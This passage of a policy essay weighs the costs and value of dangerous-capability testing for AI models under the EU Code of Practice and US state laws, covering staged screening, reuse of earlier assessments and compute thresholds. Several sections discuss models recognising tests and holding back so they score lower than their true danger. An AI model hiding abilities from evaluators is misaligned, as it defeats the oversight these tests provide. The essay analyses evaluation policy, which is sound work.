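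Without a test, releasing the model unprotected has an expected loss of 5% × €2 billion, or €100 million. Safeguards cost €40 million, so they are the better choice as long as the chance of danger is above €40 million / €2 billion, or 2%. A test is therefore useful only if one of its results could lower the estimated chance of danger below 2%.

A clear result from Test A leaves a 0.6% chance of danger, so the developer can do without safeguards. The expected cost has two parts:

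- Test A flags 14% of models, and each of these needs safeguards: 0.14 × €40 million = €5.6 million
- Test A misses a dangerous model 0.5% of the time: 0.005 × €2 billion = €10 million

The total is €15.6 million instead of €40 million, so Test A is worth up to €24.4 million.

Test B is worth nothing because the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. Even a clear result leaves a 2.3% chance of danger, which is above the 2% threshold for adding them. If the developer left them out after a clear result, its expected cost would rise to €45 million.

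The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the model seemed beforehand.

| Chance of danger before the test | Best choice without a test | Value of Test A | Value of Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | no safeguards (€2 million) | €0 | €0 |
| 1% | no safeguards (€20 million) | €13.7 million | €7.8 million |
| 2% | either (€40 million) | €31.4 million | €19.6 million |
| 5% | safeguards (€40 million) | €24.4 million | €0 |
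| 20% | safeguards (€40 million) | €0 | €0 |

Both tests are most valuable when the choice between adding safeguards and going without them is closest. If the model is almost certainly harmless, even a flag would not justify safeguards. If it is quite likely to be dangerous, the developer would still need safeguards even if Test A raised no flag, and should spend the money on them instead of the test. Riskier models therefore need more testing only up to a point.

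The two-week delay in the section on costs came to between $2.8 million and $28 million, depending on how much profit the developer lost for good. If dollars and euros are treated as equal, Test A would be worth the delay at the lower figure but not at the higher one. Even a perfect test would be worth only €38 million here, because the developer would still have to pay for safeguards 5% of the time. The developer could therefore object to any test whose burden is well above €38 million without disputing its quality.

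Computing costs matter much less. In the example from the necessity section, short agent runs detected 60% of dangerous models for €40,000, and long runs detected 85% for €150,000. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the short runs would be worth nothing in this decision, while the long runs would be worth €19.5 million and cost €110,000 more.

The legal standard is more lenient than this calculation. A test worth €24.4 million that imposes a burden of €28 million fails the economic standard, but the burden does not "clearly" outweigh the benefit. A court would probably let the regulator require the test, particularly since both numbers are uncertain.

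The calculation also assumes that the developer can act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one company's evaluation programme, argues that an evaluation is valuable only if a repair depends on it. The company received new findings every fortnight but changed its live system only three times in five months. This suggests that it received findings faster than it could act on them, although it may instead have bundled many changes into each release. Before requiring a test, a regulator could ask the developer what it would do after each possible result and whether it has the staff to do it.

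Test B's value is zero only for the decision in the example. It might still help the developer choose between types of safeguard, or help researchers design a better test. But anyone who wants to require it for those reasons should say so, because the result would not show whether this model needs safeguards.

### When the developer does not bear the harm

Most of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on people other than the developer, but the example so far has treated the developer's losses and society's losses as the same.

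Suppose the developer would bear only 10% of the €2 billion harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its expected loss from releasing the model without safeguards would be €10 million, less than the €40 million the safeguards cost, so it would skip them. Test A would be worth only €3.4 million to this developer, but it would reduce society's expected cost from €100 million to €15.6 million, a benefit of €84.4 million. If the developer bore only 5% of the harm, it would not pay for the test, because it would skip the safeguards even after a flag.

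Test B also becomes useful, because adding safeguards after a flag would reduce the expected cost to society from €100 million to €45 million. But a regulator that could require safeguards directly would reduce it to €40 million without any test. The value of a test therefore depends on what the developer would do, or what a regulator could require, without it.

Competition weakens the incentive further. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that a company's precautions achieve less if its rivals don't take similar ones, and that rivals with weaker rules put pressure on everyone else. They quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem".

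A developer's share of the loss from a disaster may be larger than any court would award, because the disaster could also damage its reputation and might destroy the company. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so its share of the largest harms is bound to be small. The EU's rules on systemic risk are meant to prevent these largest harms.

### Where the numbers would come from

The method gives clear answers because the example uses clear numbers. A real regulator would have trouble estimating each of them, including the harm.

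Some harms have no obvious price. Anterola and colleagues measure biological risk in casualties instead of money, because converting deaths into dollars would add a "contestable" number. California's SB 53 also avoids the conversion by defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But a regulator that weighs lives against a company's costs can't entirely avoid putting a price on life. If it rejects a €10 million test that would save two lives on average, it has in effect valued a life at less than €5 million. It can compare tests by their cost per life saved without setting a price, but it still has to decide when that cost is too high.

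The pre-test probability of danger is even harder to estimate. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. Without such a list, it is unclear what the probability refers to. No evidence supports the 5% in the example, and a developer and a regulator could each choose a number that gives the answer they want.

The regulator may not need a precise starting probability. Test A is worth at least €12.8 million for any starting probability between 1% and 10%, so if the burden is €3 million, the two sides can disagree about the probability within that range and still agree on the test. The value of Test B depends much more on the probability, falling from €19.6 million at 2% to nothing above about 4.4%. A regulator should be wary of requiring a test that is only worthwhile within such a narrow range.

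Rare catastrophes can change how much a test is worth. Suppose one in 1,000 dangerous models would cause €10 trillion of harm instead of €2 billion. The average harm from a dangerous model rises to about €12 billion, and the probability of danger above which safeguards are worthwhile falls from 2% to 0.33%. A clear result from Test A leaves a 0.6% chance of danger, so it no longer justifies dropping the safeguards, and the test is worth nothing. A test that detected 99% of dangerous models would still be worth about €28 million.

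So an assumption about one case in 1,000, which nobody can check, has cancelled the whole value of Test A. Leaving the catastrophe out would be misleading, but so would presenting the total as precise. A regulator could do the calculation with and without the catastrophe. If the decision changes, it depends on how seriously the regulator takes the catastrophe, and the regulator should defend that judgement openly.

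### Basing thresholds on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues make the most detailed recent attempt to put real numbers into this kind of calculation. Their paper of July 2026 is about thresholds, the levels of capability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. These are hard to compare because companies define them differently. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, for example, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues translate such thresholds into a common unit:

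expected harm per year = number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack

They calculate this for each type of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. They then adjust for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, access for vetted customers counts as less than 1, and a model that anyone can download may count as more than 1.

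For cyber risk, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added damage below the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, which they use as a reference point, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

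Frequent small attacks, such as phishing and email fraud, account for about $49.7 billion of the total, or 73%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this share is a modelling choice, because they set the figures for each type of attack to add up to $500 billion. They also leave out AI's benefits for defenders, which are probably greatest against these common attacks. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from them, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

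The comparison with SB 53 is also loose, because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat $1 billion as a rough guide to scale.

The paper makes a strong claim only about public access, where the additional harm would be about $13.6 billion, above the reference point, even if cybercrime costs just $100 billion a year. But this check varies only the cost of cybercrime. The estimates of how much AI adds are the paper's own assumptions, and if they were 14 times too high, the conclusion would no longer hold at the $100 billion figure. That would be a large error, but nobody has measured how much AI adds.

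For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues find the evidence too limited to estimate total harm. But they break an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage, which helps in deciding what to test. If a model raises the chance of successful planning from 50% to 100%, for instance, it can only double the chance of the whole attack, which remains small if the physical stages are very difficult. Most existing tests measure planning and laboratory knowledge. There are no agreed AI tests for turning a biological agent into a usable weapon or spreading it, the stages with the greatest potential consequences.

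The minimum cyber threshold the paper proposes would require enhanced safeguards once a model can complete The Last Ones, the simulated network attack mentioned in the previous section, with 100 million tokens. This threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while the earlier models in the comparison never did.

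Anterola and colleagues would apply the threshold only if the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. This doesn't work, because the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. For 1 success in 10 attempts, it is about 0.25%. If the lower end had to exceed 2%, the model would need at least 2 successes in 10.

The proposal is more useful for showing what regulators need to measure, such as how often attackers get past customer vetting, than for supplying a number to weigh against a developer's burden. Anterola and colleagues want their figures to inform where companies set thresholds, but do not think companies should base release decisions on them.

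### What precaution adds

EU law also has the precautionary principle for cases where the numbers are this uncertain. The European Court of Justice (2019) explained it in a case that began when Mr Blaise and 20 other people damaged cans of weedkiller in French shops. Their defence was that they were protecting public health, and a French court asked the European Court whether the EU's pesticide rules were cautious enough.

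Under the precautionary principle, authorities may take protective measures before a risk is fully apparent. They may restrict a product when studies are inconclusive but real harm remains likely if the risk materialises. But they must first identify the possible harm and assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable scientific data available.

Mougan and colleagues reconcile precaution with proportionality by having testers start with cheap evaluations and continue until they are sufficiently confident in their estimate of the risk. This staged approach, which the next section examines, leaves open how much confidence is sufficient. Testers might never reach enough confidence about a model that may recognise tests and hide what it can do.

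Under the value-of-information method, a developer would stop testing when no further test could change the decision at a reasonable cost. If the developer is still uncertain then, precaution is a reason to add safeguards, not to run more tests. In the example with a 5% chance of danger, a developer that has only Test B should skip it and pay for the safeguards.

Courts are unlikely to settle how cautious a regulator must be. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* concludes that judicial review can hardly give proper effect to the precautionary principle, so regulators and legislators will be responsible for applying it properly.

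### Who should have to prove what

People who favour precaution often say that a developer should have to prove its model safe before releasing it. EU pesticide law already works roughly like this. A company must apply for authorisation and submit a complete dossier of evidence, which a national authority assesses independently. In Blaise, a French court asked whether the system was cautious and impartial enough when the companies alone ran the tests. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The Court of Justice of the EU rules that the pre-market approval*, the European court found the system compatible with the precautionary principle. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model reports its reasoning to the AI Office but doesn't need approval before release.

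The argument for requiring proof of safety is that the possible losses differ in scale. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, nobody can undo the damage, but a developer that holds a model back for six months can still release it later. The best reply is that delay can also lead to deaths, for instance if the model would have helped researchers find a drug or helped defenders repair software before an attack. The size of a possible harm also doesn't justify the requirement without some idea of how likely the harm is, because one can imagine a catastrophe from almost any powerful technology.

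The argument also relies on the weakness of tests. If an evaluation can miss a danger, a regulator shouldn't treat a model as safe just because nobody has found a problem. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what must be true for a test that finds no danger to be reassuring. The testers must have considered every relevant danger and brought out the model's full ability, and a model that fails the test task must also be unable to do the real one. The paper lists seven further assumptions for tests meant to predict the dangers of future models, such as a large enough gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous capability.

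Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify these assumptions, outside experts to review them, and development to stop if the justification is inadequate. The requirement to publish seems well worth the modest burden, since it would help a regulator see where the evidence is weak. The requirement to stop is much more drastic, because Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, especially for models that act on their own. Applied strictly, their rule would halt the development of high-risk models however many tests the developer ran. Some people may well support that, but they would be arguing for a moratorium rather than a standard of proof that developers could meet.

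A standard of proof must also specify how much proof is enough. If 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million failed attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) therefore recommends asking which specific claims an evaluation establishes. It compares AI testing with early drug approval, when regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, they began to require trials that were large enough and registered in advance. Drug companies must now prove specific claims to a stated standard, which is more practical than a general duty to prove safety.

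Supporters of a duty to prove safety also point out that the developer knows the most about its model, employs many of the best specialists, and profits from the release. This is hard to dispute. The main objection is that the developer has a reason to interpret the evidence favourably. That is a reason for outsiders to check the evidence, but the developer would still have to provide it.

The opposing claim is that the regulator must justify each burden it imposes. Proportionality gives this claim a sound legal basis, but the duty is limited. The courts require careful examination and good reasons, but not proof that the benefit is larger than the burden.

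Officials also have an incentive to order too many tests, and will tend to do so, because they don't pay for the tests and may be blamed if a danger goes unnoticed. Developers have the opposite incentive to test too little, because other people would suffer the harm. The officials' incentive is a good reason to make the regulator explain its choices, but we can't infer from it whether too much testing is more common than too little.

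Before requiring a test, the regulator can reasonably be expected to explain how the result could change a decision. As the calculation for Test A shows, this requires an estimate of the risk and of the test's quality, but no proof of danger. A stricter rule that required evidence of danger before any test would go too far, because the test is often the only way to obtain that evidence.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. The developer should show that its model is safe enough to release, and the Code already requires it to explain why it considers the risks acceptable. If the regulator wants another test, it should justify requiring it. Each side needs information that the other has. The regulator should state which result would change its view and why a less burdensome test would not be enough. A developer that objects to the burden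 should provide its own figures for costs and delay. If it refuses, the regulator has little reason to give the objection much weight.

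## Testing in stages and reusing earlier results

How much testing is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a model already looks, which is hard to judge before anyone has tested it. Staged testing gets around this problem by starting with a screening evaluation, a cheap test that testers use to decide whether they need a more expensive one.

Mougan and colleagues would start with simple prompts or multiple-choice questions, which cost little and hardly interfere with the developer's business. A model that clearly fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to succeed at the real one, so this may be enough to rule out elevated risk. If the model succeeds or the result is unclear, testers move on to more realistic tasks with longer runs and more tools. In the article's cyber example, the regulator might require only HonestCyberEval, which shows the model where the flaw is, unless there are signs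 of higher risk.

Success on a test of a dangerous ability is bad news, so saying that a model "passes" the screen is confusing. It is clearer to say that the screen flags a model that does well and clears one that does badly.

### What staging saves

In this invented example, developers are about to release 20 models, 4 of which are dangerous. A full test costs €500,000 and is always right. A screen costs €20,000 and flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones.

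- Screening all 20 models costs 20 × €20,000 = €400,000.
- On average, the screen flags 3.8 of the 4 dangerous models and 4.8 of the 16 harmless ones.
- Full tests of those 8.6 models cost 8.6 × €500,000 = €4.3 million.

Staging therefore costs €4.7 million, compared with €10 million for fully testing every model. But with staging, the developers miss 0.2 dangerous models on average, and the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

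The saving disappears if the screen flags every model. The developers then pay €10.4 million, which is €400,000 more than if they had skipped the screen. In general:

average cost per model = cost of the screen + share of models flagged × cost of the full test

With these prices, staging saves money as long as the screen flags fewer than 96% of models. It helps developers behind the frontier much more than those at it. A developer with a harmless model well behind the frontier pays €170,000 on average instead of €500,000, while a developer whose model is certain to be flagged pays €520,000.

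A regulator also has to compare the saving with the harm that missed models could do. In the previous section's example, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards caused €2 billion of harm. Missing 0.2 such models would mean €400 million of expected harm, while staging saves €5.3 million. Staging would be worthwhile only if a missed model caused less than €26.5 million of harm on average.

Staging looks much better when dangerous models are rare. If only 1 in 1,000 models were dangerous, full tests of 1,000 models would cost €500 million and staged tests about €170 million. Staging would therefore save about €330 million, but the screen would miss 0.05 dangerous models on average, adding €100 million of expected harm. So a screen is most useful for models that already look harmless. If a model could well be dangerous, the developer should usually go straight to the full test, unless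 that test would cause a very expensive delay.

### Cheap tests during development

The Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, spreads testing over a model's life. Under Measure 1.2, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute available when the model runs, or the tools it can use. These evaluations may be automated and don't have to meet the Appendix 3 standards of rigour and elicitation that apply to a full assessment. If the results are worrying, the developer must test more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

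Developers choose their own trigger points but must describe and justify them in their safety frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, suggests running light tests after each doubling of effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for improvements in method. It also suggests testing after each phase of further training, before more staff teams get access, and before the model receives new tools.

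The doubling rule is cheap to follow. If a developer starts counting at 10²⁴ FLOP and trains the model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute doubles six times. Six light tests at €20,000 each cost €120,000. However, the sixth comes after 64% of the training, so the developer would need another trigger to catch abilities that appear later.

Before release, the developer must carry out a full assessment, from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, even if the model has passed every light test. Mougan and colleagues cite Measure 1.2 in support of staged testing, but the measure supports them only in part. Under it, a bad result can trigger more testing, but a good result doesn't exempt the developer from the full assessment.

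The full assessment requires a fixed series of steps, but it doesn't prescribe a fixed list of tests. Its evaluations must be "appropriate" for the model and the risk, which the Code's glossary defines partly as "suitable and necessary", the first two parts of the proportionality principle. A developer could therefore argue that if a model clearly fails a good screening test, an uplift study is unnecessary. This argument is more convincing for a small translation model than for a leading general-purpose one.

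### Reusing an earlier assessment

Reusing earlier results saves a developer the expense of running a test again. According to recital (c) of the Code, developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate to the model's risks, and Measure 1.2 repeats this for the full assessment. Suppose a developer gives a released model a new tool for running code. The developer would probably have to repeat the cyber tests but might be able to keep its earlier results on harmful manipulation.

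A result can become outdated even if the model stays the same. The Code's examples of reasons to update a model's report include a serious incident involving a similar model and a material improvement in evaluation methods. If researchers find a much better way of eliciting cyber abilities, a developer can't keep relying on a low score from the old method.

Appendix 2 also lets a developer rely on the assessment of a different model. It first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

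- **Track record:** the model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed a full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- **Visibility:** the developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has all the information it would need to assess them, including the parameters.
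- **No warning signs:** the developer has no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- **Same scenarios:** the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- **No higher scores:** the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
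- **No other relevant differences:** the developer knows of no change in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge, and explain in its report to the AI Office how the models meet these conditions.

In return, the developer does not have to appoint outside evaluators for that risk before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the model's report. If the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to send the AI Office the updated report otherwise due at least every six months for its most capable models.

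It is less clear how much of its own testing the developer can skip. METR's template assumes that light evaluations confirming the model's similarity are enough. The Code partly supports this, because it requires a developer who loses the exemption to complete any parts of the full assessment it had skipped or reduced. But the comparison benchmarks must meet the same standards as other model evaluations, including those on elicitation. They may be short, but the developer must still make a serious effort to get a high score from the model.

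Reusing earlier results probably most benefits an established developer that releases a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already tested. A new company has no earlier model of its own to compare with and can't inspect a rival's closed model. Even a rival's model that anyone can download may not qualify for comparison, because the new company might lack other necessary information, such as how the rival trained it.

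The track-record condition also has a gap, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if its developer never assessed it under the Code. More than a year of public use without a known disaster is some evidence that such a model is safe, but it isn't the same as a test. The gap matters less as these models fall further behind the frontier, because fewer new models will score as low as they do.

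### A second trigger for specific dangers

A related proposal would use cheap tests to decide which models should face the systemic-risk rules. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, recommends a "dual trigger" that combines general ability with results on safety benchmarks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study but does not necessarily share the views in it. Vanschoren worked from the third draft of the Code.

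Vanschoren argues that general ability is an imperfect guide to danger, because a model below the frontier may still be unusually willing or able to help with a cyberattack. Safety benchmarks would test for such problems directly. To limit the cost, Vanschoren suggests two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes a low-cost set of ability benchmarks, plus quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in simulated conversations with users.
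2. Models above an ability threshold, and those meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, take harder tests for specific risks. Other models are generally exempt unless the first tier raised a red flag.

The two tiers only partly solve the problem that motivates them, because a model with modest general ability but unusual skill in hacking or biology could go unnoticed. The first tier tests directly only for manipulation and loss of control. Adding a short set of cyber and biology questions to it would help and add little to the cost.

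It also matters how a regulator combines the two triggers. Suppose an ability benchmark flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, a safety benchmark flags 50% and 10%, and their errors are independent. (These figures are invented too.)

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either benchmark is enough | 90% | 28% |
| Both benchmarks must agree | 40% | 2% |

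A screen should miss as few dangerous models as possible, so the regulator should flag a model on the basis of either result. Requiring both results would clear most of the dangerous models in this example.

Existing safety benchmarks are also better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Vanschoren recommends AILuminate, among other benchmarks, but MLCommons, the organisation behind it, warns that a good result "does not mean that your model is safe". Vanschoren accepts that safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some risks, and suggests that experts update them about every six months. A poor result is therefore a good reason to test a model further, but a good result should not cancel a warning from an ability test.

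### What Anthropic tested in 2026

A model behind the frontier may receive much less testing. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the report published with the model, Anthropic says that it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks. It skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials because Sonnet 5 did not push the frontier of what Anthropic's models could do.

Anthropic ran five automated tests for biological risks, including one on designing DNA fragments that evade the screening of gene orders and another comparing the model's performance at modelling RNA sequences with that of 57 human specialists. It tested several snapshots from training and a version without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test.

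Anthropic found it hard to tell from these tests whether Sonnet 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the safeguards for models that can. More testing on that question would have been worth little, because the safeguards were already in place. On the more serious danger of novel weapons, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 was broadly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and below the threshold for that danger.

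This was closer to reusing an earlier assessment than to screening. Anthropic could do less because it had already assessed more capable models, though it explained the decision under its own safety policy, not Appendix 2. It reasoned similarly about other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the chemical and biological risk was no higher than for Claude Mythos 5. These conclusions depend on the quality of the original assessments of the stronger models.

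Cheap tests can no longer rule out some risks in the most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) explains that the company had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out a model's ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, and Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

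Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that Opus 4.6 could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* confirms that the survey was the main basis for Anthropic's conclusion, because most of the tests for this ability had been saturated. A survey of 16 people is cheap, but it isn't the more demanding test that staged testing requires when a screen no longer works, and the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

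For biological risks, Anthropic did use more demanding methods on Opus 4.6. It ran uplift trials and expert red-teaming, including some with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In cybersecurity, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that the model solved almost every challenge in the Cybench benchmark when allowed 30 attempts. If Cybench were used as a screen, it would flag any model at that level, so the developer would not avoid any further testing.

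The cards fit the prediction that staging mostly helps behind the frontier, but they are one company's account of its own decisions. They also show that the same company can be in both positions, since Anthropic had the heavier burden for Opus 4.6 and the lighter one for Sonnet 5. A rival without a frontier model would have had no stronger model of its own for comparison.

### When a screen misses an ability

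One objection to screening is that a model may fail a cheap test only because the testers did too little to help it. On one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Some of the surveyed employees also thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher if it had powerful enough tools. Small compute budgets can also hide abilities, as the results from the UK's AI Security Institute showed.

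In the example with 20 models, suppose that a quarter of the dangerous ones show their ability only with better tools than the screen provides. The detection rate falls from 95% to about 71%, and the developers miss 1.15 dangerous models on average instead of 0.2. The total cost also falls, from €4.7 million to €4.2 million, because fewer models go on to the full test. A developer that compared screens only by cost would therefore prefer the one that misses more dangerous models.

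Testers can reduce this problem if they keep the screen's cost down by using simple tasks rather than by putting in little effort. The hints in HonestCyberEval, for instance, make a failure more convincing, while a small token budget makes it less so.

Testers should also check the detection rate, which the example assumed. They could run the screen on older models that full tests have already found to be dangerous, for only €20,000 each. However, even if the screen flagged all 10 of 10 such models, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Newer models may also hide their abilities in ways that older ones did not.

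These are good reasons not to clear a frontier model based on a screen alone. They are weaker for a model that is far less capable than others on the market, because better tools would have to improve it greatly before it added much to the existing risk. Requiring a full test of such a model to guard against a weak screen could easily be excessive.

### When similar scores hide different risks

Comparing a new model with a reference model is only safe if similar scores mean similar risks, and Sonnet 5 shows why this can fail. According to Anthropic, it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, but it was also less well aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models.

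Sonnet 5 might therefore be similarly safe to Mythos 5 for the risk of automated AI research but not for loss of control, where a model's tendencies matter as much as its abilities. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, would also be hard to use as a reference because it was less capable. Anthropic rated the alignment risk as very low, so this may not matter much for Sonnet 5, but the Code is right to require a separate comparison for each risk.

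Evaluation awareness can also distort the comparison. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest. But if a new model recognises a test that the reference model did not, and holds back, the two could score the same even though the new one is more dangerous.

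A lightweight benchmark may also be too small to show that two models are equally capable. If two models each solve half of the tasks on a 100-task benchmark, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points. Cutting it to 2 points would take about 4,800 tasks, or fewer if both models attempted the same tasks and tended to succeed on the same ones.

The Code also requires that the new model score no higher on any relevant benchmark. If two identical models were tested on ten independent benchmarks, the new one would score higher on at least one about 99.9% of the time by chance. The rule can work only if the developer may ignore small differences, and the developer makes the initial decision about what counts as small.

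Small increases can also add up. If each new model scores 1 point higher than the last and then becomes the reference for the next, the fifth new model will score 5 points above the original, even though no model was clearly different from its predecessor. The Code doesn't clearly rule this out. A regulator could prevent it by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that went through the full assessment.

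If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped. That seems long, given that Anthropic published system cards for at least four models between February and July 2026. A model could spend much of its commercial life under an exemption that is no longer justified. The AI Office could reasonably ask for the most important missing tests much sooner, particularly if the reason for doubting the reference model also applies to the new one.

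Still, requiring a complete set of tests for every release would be hard to justify. Anthropic published the cards for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 only 33 days apart, and an eight-week laboratory trial like the one described earlier would not have fitted between them. Such a trial would probably reveal very little about a model that is weaker in every relevant respect than one its developer has thoroughly tested. The specialists' time would be better spent on the next model that is likely to set a record.

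## Which developers and models should be covered

Staged testing reduces the burden on developers, but legislators still have to decide which developers must evaluate their models. They usually use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value and puts everyone above it under more scrutiny. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI.

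The main possible criteria for coverage are training compute, measured capability, the company's revenue or spending, and reach (how widely people use the model or can obtain it). Compute, capability and reach are rough guides to how much harm a model could do, while revenue mostly indicates how much testing the company can afford. Proportionality depends on both the potential harm and the developer's ability to pay. But if revenue decides who is covered at all, a dangerous model can go untested because its developer has little revenue.

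### The rules in force

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, so its developer must fulfil the duties in Article 55.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

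The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the copy of the Act published by Prighter, a compliance firm, it can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise on enforcement. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Bommasani and colleagues summarise as including the model's number of parameters (its adjustable values), the size of the dataset, the cost, time and energy of training, benchmark results, and reach.

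Under Annex XIII, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market because of its reach. This is only one factor in the Commission's decision and does not create systemic-risk duties by itself.

The US state laws use both compute and revenue to define which developers they cover. Under California's SB 53, a "frontier developer" is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows these definitions, and Illinois uses the same revenue figure for its annual audit requirement.

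| Law | Compute or model test | Company or reach test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | none |
| EU AI Act, designation | capability, parameters, data and other Annex XIII criteria | reach, including 10,000 business users |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ FLOP | more than $500 million in revenue for the main duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ FLOP | more than $500 million in revenue |
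| Illinois, SB 315 | applies to frontier developers | more than $500 million in revenue for the audit |

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the EU sets no revenue floor. A start-up could therefore face the full systemic-risk duties in Europe but very few in California for the same model.

### What training compute can and cannot show

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

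training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cross the threshold, though the two versions would be almost equally capable.

The main advantage of compute is that the developer can calculate it before training starts. The developer then has months to prepare its evaluations, and a regulator can impose duties that apply during training. Bommasani and colleagues add that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute and that data centre operators may be able to verify the figure.

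Training compute is a weak guide to danger. As methods improve, developers need less of it to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models. It also catches models that used a lot of compute without becoming especially capable. Compute also doesn't reflect whether the developer keeps the model behind its own safeguards or lets anyone download it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone" and may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply, for deciding who deserves a closer look.

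Some commenters on the draft wanted a stronger rejection of compute thresholds, and others considered them useful and necessary. None denied that the thresholds have significant flaws.

### A threshold that catches too many models

The EU threshold is becoming less selective. In a statement published with the Code (included in the Future of Life Institute's edition), the independent experts who chaired its drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, because the Act's definition refers to risks specific to the most advanced models. They warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out these models, since by some estimates hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

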